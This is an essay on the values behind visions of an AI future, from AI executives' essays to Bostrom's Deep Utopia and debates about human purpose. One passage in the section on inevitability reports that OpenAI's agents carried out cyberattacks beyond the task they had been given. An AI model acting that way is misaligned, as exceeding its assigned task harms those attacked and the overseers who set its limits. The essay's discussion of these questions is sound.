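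Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, use the idea to compare three manifestos about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, wants research to serve marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the three on four dimensions:

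- **The future:** what the society to come looks like, and whether AI appears in it as a solution or a threat.
- **Social order and values:** who wins, who loses, and which values the writers stress.
- **Science and technology:** whether AI continues earlier progress or breaks with it.
- **Determinism and agency:** whether people can still change the course of events.

Andreessen states his values openly, for instance that "everything good is downstream of growth". DAIR's most distinctive value is refusal, the idea that not building something can be a principled choice. MIRI's central value is survival, which almost everybody shares, so there is little to dispute when we apply the denial test to it. There is more to dispute in MIRI's remedy, a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence. A reader who thinks such strong central control is a grave evil in itself would like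 a future with the switch much less, even if it kept her safe.

According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, all three texts are deterministic. MIRI treats catastrophe as virtually certain without drastic action, Andreessen treats free markets as the only road to prosperity, and DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist. "Deterministic" seems too strong, because MIRI and DAIR both think action could change the outcome. A doctor who says a tumour will kill the patient unless a surgeon removes it isn't a fatalist. The three have a narrower similarity, in that each thinks only one sort of remedy can change the outcome. The comparison also rests on one text per group, so it is better evidence about those texts than about the movements behind them.

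Similar assumptions appear in policy. The 2023 US executive order on AI made 10²⁶ computing operations a trigger for regulation, and Oldenburg and Papyshev object that this equates the scale of a computation with its danger. They do not settle how such ideas reach officials.

Four plainer questions are more useful for the essays from AI companies: what the problem is, who acts, what people do all day, and what the writer calls inevitable. The third question has no close counterpart among the four dimensions, but it helps show which activities the writer thinks people can do without.

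### Amodei's two essays

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, which he likens to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He guesses that such AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into that period, defeat most diseases and help poor countries grow. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and offer other countries its benefits in exchange for their support. People would keep their place in the economy for a while, but in the long run he expects AI to become so cheap and effective that the present economic arrangements stop making sense.

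Much of this easily passes the denial test. The medical chapters depend on the value of health, and a parent whose child has leukaemia won't ask why health matters. The chapter on work and meaning is easier to dispute. Amodei writes that meaning "comes mostly from human relationships and connection, not from economic labor". His reasons are that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind, and that he enjoys swimming, video games and cycling up mountains although others are much better at them.

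Those examples show that people can enjoy an activity that someone else does better. They don't show that people can do without being needed. Suppose that being needed is a large part of a good life for many people. The cures look as good as they did before, but the economy at the end of the essay looks much worse, particularly in one arrangement Amodei floats, where AI systems run the economy and hand out resources to humans according to what the systems think is worth rewarding. (He says that all his suggestions for the economy have many possible problems.)

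Amodei's essay also presupposes, less obviously, that people should accept the benefits of AI. He worries about an "opt out" problem, in which people decline those benefits, and hopes that it will "peter out over time". Most readers will agree with him if he has in mind a child who goes without a vaccine. But if declining a technology can be a reasonable way to live, as DAIR holds and the Amish have long held, then a future in which people stop refusing contains a loss that he doesn't account for.

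Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies also depends on more than a dislike of tyranny. He argues that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, because the alternative is AI controlled by autocrats. A citizen of a country outside the coalition might hate autocracy as much as he does and still think her country should help set those terms instead of receiving benefits for its support. If she is right, the plan may be the least bad one available, but it is less inspiring than he makes it sound.

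In January 2026 Amodei published a much darker sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he compares humanity to a teenager about to receive almost unimaginable power. The dangers he lists include terrorists, dictators, mass unemployment and AI systems that act on their own aims. He looks mainly to AI companies and democratic governments to act, and asks for limited rules at first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

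The metaphor of growing up also carries a value. If building powerful AI is part of growing up, a civilisation that never built it would never reach adulthood. If a mature civilisation might instead choose not to build some things, the dangers of AI are just as bad, but refusing to build it becomes one way to pass the test. Amodei argues that refusing is impossible, but he says much less about whether it would be good if it were possible.

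The second essay is more careful about agency than the first. Amodei imagines an AI that watches a person's every move and tells her what to do and say, which gives her a "good" life without freedom or any pride in accomplishment. He plainly thinks this would be bad, so he must value more than pleasant results. Yet a few lines later he calls the question of whether people will find purpose "a matter of attitude", and says that society must break the link between economic value and self-worth. A change of attitude might well help a laid-off accountant who feels worthless, but it would not restore her influence over government, which Amodei says citizens may lose if they have no economic leverage.

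### Altman and the subsistence farmer

Sam Altman (2025) is more cheerful in *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thinks the problem has always been a shortage of intelligence and energy, and that with plenty of both, "and good governance", people can in theory have anything else. Altman, who runs OpenAI, writes that the whole industry is building "a brain for the world". He predicts that in the 2030s people will still love their families, be creative, play games and swim in lakes. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks people will find new things to do because they can adapt to almost anything.

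Altman supports this by imagining a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, who would say that many people today have fake jobs and are playing games to entertain themselves. He hopes that people today would find the jobs of a thousand years from now very fake too, and he has no doubt that those jobs will feel important and satisfying to the people who do them.

The farmer example is a good warning against snobbery about other people's work, but the same argument would excuse any change that people eventually got used to. If a job should make a difference to someone as well as feel important, then a world full of satisfying fake jobs starts to resemble Nozick's tank, except that the workers have real colleagues. Altman's argument depends on the value judgment that lasting satisfaction is enough, and he doesn't argue for it.

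Altman might reply that he doesn't trust every satisfaction. The same essay calls social media feeds an example of misaligned AI, because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. That rules out a good deal. He set a similar standard when OpenAI launched the video app Sora in September 2025, saying the company would change the app, and if necessary close it, unless most users looking back over six months felt that their lives were better for having used it. But this standard still measures a life by how its owner feels about it later, so it would miss the harm to someone who doesn't regret his evenings of scrolling because he has forgotten what else he used to want.

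Commentators have mostly attacked other parts of the essay. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman wants to persuade people that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be. That is a dispute about forecasts, which the denial test can't help with. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, which favours rapid growth, notes that Altman is hardly disinterested and that even his title makes the change sound manageable. The word "gentle" does give the reader a judgement before any facts.

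### Zuckerberg, Suleyman and Mechanize

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes companies that would direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity to live on handouts. He wants everyone to have their own superintelligent assistant to help them pursue their goals. He expects people to spend less time on productivity software and more on creating and connecting. He also expects glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears to become people's main computers.

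Of all these writers, Zuckerberg emphasizes individual agency most. He also assumes that people have aims before the assistant arrives. If people form many of their aims with other people, or by struggling with something for a while, an assistant present at every conversation may influence the aims it is supposed to serve. His vision also depends on a value judgment about privacy. Someone who thinks a dinner with friends should go unrecorded will see the glasses as a drawback, however helpful they are, and so may her friends, who didn't buy them.

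Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft set out his vision of "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He wants very capable systems that stay within limits and under human control, and that work on particular problems such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. He rejects the idea of a race and openly states the value on which his vision depends, that human beings matter more than AI. But he doesn't say which human beings he means. A system that helps cure a disease can serve humanity because nearly everybody wants the cure. When people disagree, as they do about bail or school admissions, only some of them control an AI that is under human control.

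*The Future of AI Is Already Written*, a 2025 essay by the start-up Mechanize, leaves the least room for choice. Mechanize builds training environments meant to help AI automate all work. It argues that people discover technologies more than they choose them, because inventors often arrive at the same idea at about the same time, and civilisations isolated from one another developed many of the same tools. Mechanize concludes that full automation is coming and that people can decide only whether to speed it up. It argues that they should, because of the wealth automation would bring.

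Simultaneous invention is good evidence that somebody will invent a thing once its ingredients are available, but much weaker evidence of what societies will then do with it. France and Germany had the same nuclear physics, but France built its electricity supply on reactors and Germany closed its own. Many countries that could build nuclear weapons haven't. Mechanize could reply that full automation would be far more profitable than reactors. That is a fair point, but it shows only that full automation is likely, and the title claims it is inevitable.

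| Vision | What is the problem? | Who acts? | What do people do all day? | What is inevitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Disease, poverty, autocracy | AI systems, AI companies, a coalition of democracies | Spend time with others, play, take on hard projects | The broad destination, though people must fight for democracy |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Surviving the arrival of powerful AI | AI companies and democratic governments | Find purpose in stories and projects they love | The creation of powerful AI, probably |
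| Altman, 2025 | Scarce intelligence and energy | The AI industry, within bounds that society sets | Love their families, create, play, do new kinds of job | Faster progress, and people adapting to it |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | Central control of superintelligence | Individuals with personal assistants | Create and connect | Superintelligence, but not its use |
| Suleyman, 2025 | Superintelligence without limits | Developers who keep it under control | Learn and work with an AI companion | Very little |
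| Mechanize, 2025 | Delay in reaching abundance | Economic and technical forces | Enjoy much greater wealth, with few details | Full automation |

The fourth column is the thinnest. Amodei and Altman both mention swimming, and neither describes anyone sitting on a jury or nursing a parent. That may be because nobody needs persuading that swimming will survive. But the activities that are hardest to assign are the ones in which other people depend on the result, and those hardly appear. (Nick Bostrom's "solved world", in which technology can meet practical needs without human effort, faces the question directly.)

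### What "inevitable" covers

A claim that a future is inevitable can take the place of a value judgment, because if that future is coming anyway, the author doesn't have to show that it is worth choosing.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that it was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", if not earlier. If one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, the autocracies would carry on. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible, using export controls on chips to delay the autocracies and give democracies a little time to be careful.

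Eight months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond the task they had been given. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. He asked for a slowdown rather than a halt, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

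The two essays are closer than these quotations suggest, since both call for democracies to stay ahead and both rely on chip controls. Still, the earlier essay treats a coordinated slowdown by companies as hardly worth attempting, while the later one says they must attempt it. Altman, whose 2025 essay had described humanity as past the event horizon, supported the proposal. Elon Musk endorsed it too, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

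Calling powerful AI "inevitable" combines three claims: that somebody will build it sooner or later, that it will arrive at roughly the current pace, and that people will hand over their work and decisions to it. The methods for building AI are simple and rivals are eager to build it, which is strong evidence for the first claim and some evidence for the second. It is weak evidence for the third, which depends on courts, employers, voters and parents as well as engineers. Someone can accept the first claim and still refuse to let a machine sentence criminals.

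None of this proves that slowing down will work. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China and protect American dominance. Both reactions are roughly what one would expect from reading the January essay.

But such predictions can help bring about what they predict. Each firm in the earlier table of two rivals automates partly because it expects the other to. If the heads of both firms announce that nobody can hold back, each gives the other a reason to automate. Amodei recognises this problem in his opponents' idea that doom is inevitable, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can slow the technology down could also be self-fulfilling.

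Karpf (2026) takes the opposite view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He thinks that technologies develop wherever the money is, and that regulation changes where that is. He welcomes Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to go public. His claim that nothing is inevitable goes too far, because some things about AI are probably settled, such as the fact that people won't forget how to build it. But his question about who should act is a good one, and it applies to nearly every row of the table.

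### The values critics presuppose

Critics of these visions have presupposed values of their own. In *AI for Just Work*, Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh (2025) argue that the dominant view among AI researchers is that AI is for replacing human workers and raising productivity. They break the justification for this view into four claims: advancing AI may solve very hard problems, including AI's own flaws; replacing people will free them from toil; the extra productivity will make everyone prosperous; and when AI does harm, the cause is usually somebody's bad intentions.

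Jin and colleagues' best objection to the dominant picture concerns prosperity. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to argue that workers share in the gains from technology only when it makes extra workers worth hiring and when workers have the power to bargain. This is a factual claim about economic history, and it would count against the dominant picture even for someone who cared only about income. The evidence that the picture is dominant is less convincing. Jin and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, but a researcher who expects machines to take over all jobs need not want them to. An analysis of 100 highly cited papers is more relevant, because it found that the papers emphasized the values of performance, efficiency and novelty.

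They propose replacing this picture with one based on three assumptions. The first is that AI models are only simplifications of the world and depend on human experience. The second is that nobody's work is worth less than anybody else's. The third is that the values of work, along with other essential human, social and environmental values, come before growth, productivity and efficiency. They derive rules from these assumptions, including that people may reject AI, that researchers must study a system's weaknesses as thoroughly as its strengths, and that designers should try to increase workers' power. On the same basis, they want the makers of an artificial medical scan to label it clearly wherever it appears, because it isn't a record of any patient's body.

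If the third assumption is wrong, and cheaper medicine or food sometimes matters more than the value of the work that goes into producing it, the future Jin and colleagues envision looks much worse, especially to people who are poor or ill. They would deny that the two have to conflict, because they think better choices could keep the benefits of AI without the harms. That may be true in many cases, but an assumption about which value comes first matters only when we can't have both.

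Jin and colleagues also define work as meaningful, fulfilling activity and as a means to a flourishing life. On that definition, a machine that takes someone's work always takes something good from them. But the definition may not fit some jobs, such as cleaning sewers. If much actual work isn't fulfilling, the complaint that replacement impoverishes people's lives is weaker, though the argument about bargaining power is unaffected. To their credit, Jin and colleagues set out their assumptions and compare them to axioms, which makes them far easier to dispute than anything in the executives' essays. They also say they chose to prioritize the perspectives of vulnerable groups.

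Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, seem to have the least utopian view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject the idea that the technology determines its own future. They expect its effects to unfold over decades, as those of electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They offer their view of AI as a description, a prediction and a recommendation.

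That combination makes the word "normal" ambiguous. In the prediction it means AI will spread like earlier technologies, and in the recommendation it suggests the result will be acceptable. Electricity was normal in the first sense and still changed nearly everything people did at home and at work. AI has progressed faster in mathematics in 2026 than many people expected, but this doesn't settle the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from how quickly people put it to use.

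Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI. People keep authority in this future, which counts strongly in its favour for anyone who fears gradual disempowerment. But if people also need to do some of the work themselves, a working life spent supervising machines looks rather bleak. Bainbridge's operators, who switched their plant to manual when they could, would probably agree. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they were forecasting jobs, not recommending them. That is partly true, but readers find this future reassuring because they value people remaining in charge.

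### Does an ideology's history refute it?

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do more or less anything, grew out of a group of overlapping ideologies. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many members of these movements hope that technology will let people overcome biological limits or fill the universe with valuable lives. Gebru and Torres also argue that the group inherited important ideas from the twentieth-century eugenics movement.

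Even if the history is right, it doesn't show that any particular vision is wrong. One person may want to cure Alzheimer's disease because she is a transhumanist and another because his mother has it, but the cure is equally valuable either way. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a fallacy, and dismissing *AI for Just Work* because it draws on critical theory would be equally fallacious.

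The bundle also includes people who want opposite things. Oldenburg and Papyshev separate those who fear extinction from those who want to accelerate AI because the two groups assess its risks differently. The first group asks for a global off switch, while the second asks for no regulation. Both have roots in the movements that Gebru and Torres list, so belonging to the bundle doesn't show whether someone wants more AI or less.

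The history is more useful for deciding what to test. A reader who knows it might suspect that *Machines of Loving Grace* depends on the transhumanist value that people should go beyond their biology. If that value is mistaken, the hope that people may live as long as they want looks less attractive, as does some of what Amodei calls biological freedom. But ending most diseases looks as good as ever, and he leaves uploading minds out of his forecast because he thinks it would take longer. On this test, the most attractive parts of the essay don't depend on transhumanism.

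Knowing the history of eugenics can also alert readers to how writers rank people by intelligence. Amodei fears that AI will displace people of "lower intellectual ability" first and that they could become an underclass. He is warning against this, so calling him a eugenicist for it would be absurd. But it is fair to ask whether a single scale of ability, with AI moving up from the bottom, is a good way to describe what nurses, joiners and programmers can do.

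Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument, which could be right regardless of the history of transhumanism. They point out that engineers test a product against its intended use, and that a system meant to do everything has no intended use to test it against. They would prefer systems with a well-defined purpose. Suleyman, who works for a company their criticism would cover, recommends something similar.

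Genealogy does matter for trust. Readers can't check most of what an executive writes about models that only his company has seen, so they have to rely partly on his judgement. His ideology and his shares in the company could both affect that judgement, which gives readers reason to look for independent evidence.

### Is it trivial that visions have values?

A sceptic could say that this is obvious, because a vision describes a desirable future and without values it would only be a forecast. Amodei himself admits that his vision "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with".

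Readers need to know which values a vision of the future with AI carries, because it is trivial to say that it carries some. Altman's vision depends on lasting satisfaction being enough, and Amodei's treats opting out as a problem that should fade. Many readers would reject these values if they were stated plainly, and others would defend them.

Amodei also suggests that many attempts to imagine a good world lead to roughly the same vision. He writes that basic intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to argue with, and that people who follow them through arrive at democracy and the rule of law. This is plausible for democracy but much less so for the division of labour between people and machines. Andreessen, the researchers at DAIR and Pope Leo could all endorse autonomy and fairness, but they would still disagree about whether a program may run a school.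 Autonomy could mean freedom from drudgery, a say in what the program does, or the right to reject it.

The denial test doesn't settle such disagreements, and two honest people can apply it to the same essay and get different results. A reader who has never wanted to be needed may deny that value and notice no change. When two readers' results differ, they at least learn what they disagree about, which they could not have learned from better forecasts.

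## Human purpose if machines do everything better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts from a world in which machines do everything better than people, while the essays from AI companies mostly stop short of that point. Bostrom supposes that people have developed superintelligent AI safely and ethically, and use it well. He calls the result a "solved world", where no practical purpose requires human effort, a condition he calls "post-instrumental", and where people can also reshape their own bodies and minds.

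Not everybody in a solved world would get what they want. In *The path to utopia*, a 2024 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. The one with the smaller yacht couldn't earn a bigger one by working, because nobody would pay him to do what a machine does better and more cheaply. Calum Chace, who writes about AI, finds a solved world implausible, since solving one problem has always revealed several more. He may be right, but new problems would give people a purpose only if people could help solve them.

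Imagining that machines do everything better is useful even to someone who doubts that it will happen. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) quotes Bostrom's comparison with a particle accelerator, which creates extreme conditions so that physicists can study the elementary parts of matter. A father who teaches his daughter to read enjoys it and does her good, and there may be nobody else to do it. It is hard to tell how much each of these matters to him without imagining some of them gone.

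### Shallow and deep redundancy

People are shallowly redundant when machines do all the paid work but people still have to do some things for themselves, such as keeping fit. They are deeply redundant when they don't have to do even those things. Hammerton's examples of deep redundancy are tiny robots that condition a person's body while she sleeps, and AI-directed brain editing that gives her new knowledge without study. Brain editing would be very hard because, as Bostrom explains to Bi (2025) in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, a machine would have to read a vast number of connections in her brain, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging what she already knows. Deep redundancy could therefore come long after shallow redundancy.

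Bostrom regards shallow redundancy as the lesser problem. Futurism quotes him as saying, "The goal is full unemployment." He thinks people would need a culture of leisure, in which schools prepared children for conversation, art, sport and nature instead of jobs.

Research on people who stop working is a poor guide to whether this would succeed. In one of the better studies, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the effect lasted. The comparison is sound because chance picked the winners. But the winners still lived in a society that had a use for them, and if they got bored they could look for a job or volunteer. Unemployed people are usually in a worse position than anyone in a solved world, because they lose income and standing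 while their neighbours keep theirs. Retired people can look back on a career, and their families may still depend on them.

Raising a child shows how much further deep redundancy goes than shallow redundancy. Suppose a woman with a two-year-old son is only shallowly redundant. Machines do her old job in an accounts office, and she has an income without it. She still has to get her son to eat, teach him to talk and calm him down at three in the morning, and he would be much worse off if she stopped. She no longer has the purpose her job gave her, but she has more time to raise her son, which probably matters more to her.

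If parents become deeply redundant, machines can raise children better than they can. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom's book: "A superintelligent AI could build a perfect parent substitute." Bostrom adds that parents might then be slightly harming their children whenever they indulged in "DIY parenting". Parents can't reply that children need parents who sometimes get things wrong, because an AI nanny could be "flawed in all the right ways" (Arena Magazine, *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*).

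Bostrom's own answer, in the interview with Bi, is that continuing a relationship between two particular people has value. A robot that replaced the mother would destroy that value even if it looked exactly like her and nobody ever noticed. This is convincing, because if her son learned at twenty that a replica had taken her place when he was four, he would feel that he had lost his mother, however happy his childhood had been. But the answer applies only to relationships that already exist, so it doesn't explain why parents should raise a newborn themselves instead of giving it to the machine at birth.

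They could reply that a slight harm doesn't outweigh their wish to know their child. People already accept something similar, since nobody thinks a baby should go to the couple next door just because they are a little more patient. A large harm would be different. If a machine could detect meningitis hours before the mother would, she ought to let it watch for the symptoms, but she could still read her son his bedtime story. So even a deeply redundant parent would have reason to keep some parts of parenting. But bringing up children wouldn't fill a very long life, as Chace notes. Twenty years with a child would be 2% of a thousand-year life.

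### Bostrom's five defences

Bostrom offers what he calls "five rings of defence" against the thought that life in a solved world would be futile. They run from the easiest to secure to the hardest:

- **Pleasure.** Technology could make people feel far better than anyone feels now.
- **Experience texture.** People could take their pleasure in something worthwhile, such as beauty or an important truth.
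- **Activity for its own sake.** They could do things as well as contemplate them.
- **Artificial purpose.** They could set themselves goals in order to have the activity of pursuing them, as golfers do.
- **Sociocultural entanglement.** Other people and shared traditions could give them reasons to do things in person.

Machines can't replace people in the first two, since nobody can enjoy a sunset for someone else. Bostrom told Coda Story that a fully automated Disneyland would still need children to enjoy it. He thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly and might change their minds if they tried what would be available. They probably would, but that is weak evidence of pleasure's value, because a strong enough drug could win over almost anyone, whether or not a life spent taking it was good.

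Someone who wants her life to make a difference will find the first two defences irrelevant. Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of meaning in life, holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that people in a solved world would fail this standard. He replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, with better opportunities to do so than people have today, and asks why that shouldn't be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this view of meaning against its rivals nor explains how to weigh lost meaning against added pleasure, which a person would need to know before choosing such a life.

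Another review, Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Bostrom takes his own culture's attachment to purpose for granted and overlooks traditions that discourage it. A monk who has spent decades learning to strive less might be comfortable in a solved world. This suggests that people could learn to live without purpose, but the monk chose to do so, whereas many others would have no alternative.

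Bostrom also hopes that people would discover "quiet values". In the interview with Clearer Thinking, he compares these to stars, which are hidden in the daytime by the brightness of the sun. At present, pain and injustice rightly take up most of people's moral attention. Without them, people might care more about honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. The idea is attractive, and some quiet values clearly exist already, since people tend the graves of grandparents they never met. Nobody knows whether there are enough of them to fill a life.

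### Games, and whether a made-up purpose is real

The philosopher Bernard Suits considered a world without need in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as trying to bring about a particular state of affairs while following rules that forbid more efficient ways of doing it, and accepting those rules only because they make the activity possible (Idrottsforum). His shorter version was "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (The Marginalian, 2026). For example, a golfer wants to get the ball in the hole, but she wouldn't be playing golf if she put it there by hand.

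In Suits's utopia, as Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) describes it, mind-reading machines will build a house for anyone who thinks of one. Nobody has to do one thing to get another, so all that is left to do is play games. Suits welcomed this and thought it showed what people would find worth doing if they were free to choose. *Utopia and the meaning of life* (2019), a later article on his book, concludes that people should look for challenges to overcome for their own sake.

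Mitchell complains in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that scholars of games rarely get beyond Suits's short definition and miss a doubt he raises at the end of the book. Suits imagines a utopia where one man insists on building houses himself and another insists on doing science without looking up the answers the computers already have. By Suits's definition, both are playing games. The Grasshopper then foresees that such people will decide a life of games is hardly worth living, persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that solved problems need solving again, and eventually ban the computers.

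A purpose that someone makes up for herself can organise years of effort, and she can fail at it and care a great deal that she failed. A mountaineer's purpose is real in this sense, even though the mountain didn't need climbing. But it makes demands on her only while she chooses to pursue it. If she gives up mountaineering, nothing is worse unless she or somebody else minds. When a nurse stays at home from an understaffed hospital, her patients suffer whatever she thinks about it. Some people would be glad to be free of such demands. However, a nurse who does the job for the sake of her patients can't simply decide to love bandaging for its own sake, so the advice to seek out challenges will work best for people who already enjoy them.

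Games might also become less exciting in a solved world. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, considers weightlifting, where success depends mostly on biology and training. If scientists fully understood both, a computer could tell each lifter exactly how much she could lift after a year. If people had robot bodies, whoever could afford the best one would win. His argument works better for weightlifting than for most games. Two friends who play chess don't know who will win, and a computer's estimate that one of them has a 60% chance wouldn't spoil the game. Even the weightlifter would still have to lift the weight, though she would lose the hope of surprising everyone, which matters more to champions than to people who train with their friends.

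### When a machine could finish the job at any moment

In a solved world, anyone who did something the slow way would know that a machine could do it at once. This hardly matters for games. A mountain climber, as New Statesman (2019) points out, would refuse a helicopter ride. But someone carrying insulin to a village cut off by snow would be wrong to refuse one, because the villagers need the insulin and don't care how it arrives. Since a helicopter would always be available in a solved world, people could still climb mountains for the sake of climbing, but they would no longer be helping the village by carrying insulin up on foot.

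The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that shortcuts can spoil a challenge too. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a summary of his posts on "fun theory", which is about what a future would need for people to enjoy living in it, he claims that a shortcut makes a challenge feel less real even to someone who refuses to take it. This seems true where risk is part of the appeal. Someone crossing a desert with a rescue button is less alone than they may have wanted to be. But it seems false of crosswords, which people still enjoy even though the answers are often printed in the same newspaper.

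Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia's technology would not work, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse would be in real danger. Alexander likes this idea better than anything else in the book, but he asks what should happen if the dying climber regrets her choice and calls for help. If rescuers come, the danger was never quite as real as she wanted. If they stay away because she signed a form, they are letting her die to keep a hobby meaningful. Climbers today accept the risk of getting into trouble where nobody can reach them, but nobody has to decide to leave them there.

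### Danaher on cyborgs and virtual worlds

*Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) focuses on people who still have jobs. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation opens "achievement gaps", good results for which no person can take the credit. An achievement gap is the reverse of a responsibility gap, the term philosophers use when a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem is close to being an achievement gap, although the people who built the model can claim some of the credit.

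People who lose one achievement to a machine may be able to move on to higher-level work, but in a solved world there would be no useful work to move on to. Danaher had already considered that case in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He welcomes the end of most paid work, which he thinks is often bad for the people who do it. He worries more about automation in the rest of life, because it could cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. He compares two ways of responding:

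- **A cyborg utopia.** People combine themselves with machines, for example through brain implants, so that they can keep up and go on being useful.
- **A virtual utopia.** People leave the useful work to machines and spend their time on games and similar pursuits with low stakes. Danaher uses "virtual" broadly, so an amateur football league would count as well as a computer simulation.

He prefers the virtual utopia, partly because the technology for the cyborg utopia is a long way off and partly because the cyborg utopia might preserve the competition that makes working life unpleasant. The cyborg utopia has another weakness. A surgeon with an implant is useful only while she and the implant together do better than a machine alone. If the machine keeps improving and her brain slows the pair down, the machine will eventually do better without her. She could replace more and more of herself,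 but at some point it becomes unclear whether she has kept her purpose or been replaced by something else that has one.

The virtual utopia doesn't depend on keeping up with machines. It preserves difficulty, skill, the internal goods of a practice and, on Bradford's account, achievement, but gives up the usefulness that the cyborg utopia was meant to save. Danaher thinks people could also develop virtues through games. This is plausible for patience and fairness, but less so for courage and generosity, which normally involve giving up or risking something that matters. For example, a player who gives away half her gold in a simulation shows little generosity if the simulation supplies unlimited gold.

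### Yudkowsky on main characters

Yudkowsky's strongest objection to many utopias is that people become minor characters in them. His main example, in *Amputation of Destiny*, is the Culture, the society in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. Its citizens are healthy, rich and free, and superintelligent machines called Minds run everything important. According to Banks, the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is "the urge not to feel useless", and it sends out missions to improve less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds could do this better and faster too, and he doesn't think people can live on "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash".

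He finds the same fault in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, where four children help to defeat the White Witch, but Aslan does the part that matters. His remedy is to keep vastly superior minds out of the way while humans slowly become more intelligent. He would build the first superintelligence without consciousness, if possible, so that it wouldn't be a new person who overshadowed everyone else. He would also prefer a good future to depend on stable rules that are the same for everybody, rather than on a machine that arranges each person's life.

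A purpose that one person gives another seems to survive only if the recipient can know where it came from. Suppose a retired engineer volunteers to check the safety of a bridge, and later learns that a machine had already checked it and that the council invented the job to keep him busy. He would feel humiliated, even though he had enjoyed the work and done it well. Players in a chess tournament don't feel humiliated, because they know that the result has no further use.

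The talk of main characters is less convincing, since hardly anyone is a main character in history now. A bus driver in Leeds has almost no influence on civilisation, and the existence of far cleverer physicists hasn't spoiled his life. He is the main character in a smaller story about his family, his friends and his street. Yudkowsky partly allows for this in *31 Laws of Fun*, which observes that people evolved in bands of about fifty and do badly when they have to compare themselves with billions. But if a small enough circle protects people from being overshadowed by other people, it might also protect them from being overshadowed by the Minds, as long as the Minds didn't join it.

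Readers of *Amputation of Destiny* saw a problem with humanity growing up slowly. Some people would want to become as intelligent as possible as fast as possible, and the first to succeed would overshadow everyone else just as a Mind would. Preventing this would mean holding someone back because others weren't ready. Another reader argued that people need the Minds to protect them from those who would otherwise seize power by force. If that is so, keeping the machines out of the way would preserve people's role in shaping their own history, but a few people might end up with most of the control.

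### Being needed by someone in particular

Bostrom's last defence avoids these problems because it relies on people wanting things from one another. He gives Clearer Thinking the example of two people, A and B. A wants B's wishes to come true, and B wishes for A to do something without a machine's help. A then has a purpose that no machine, however capable, can fulfil.

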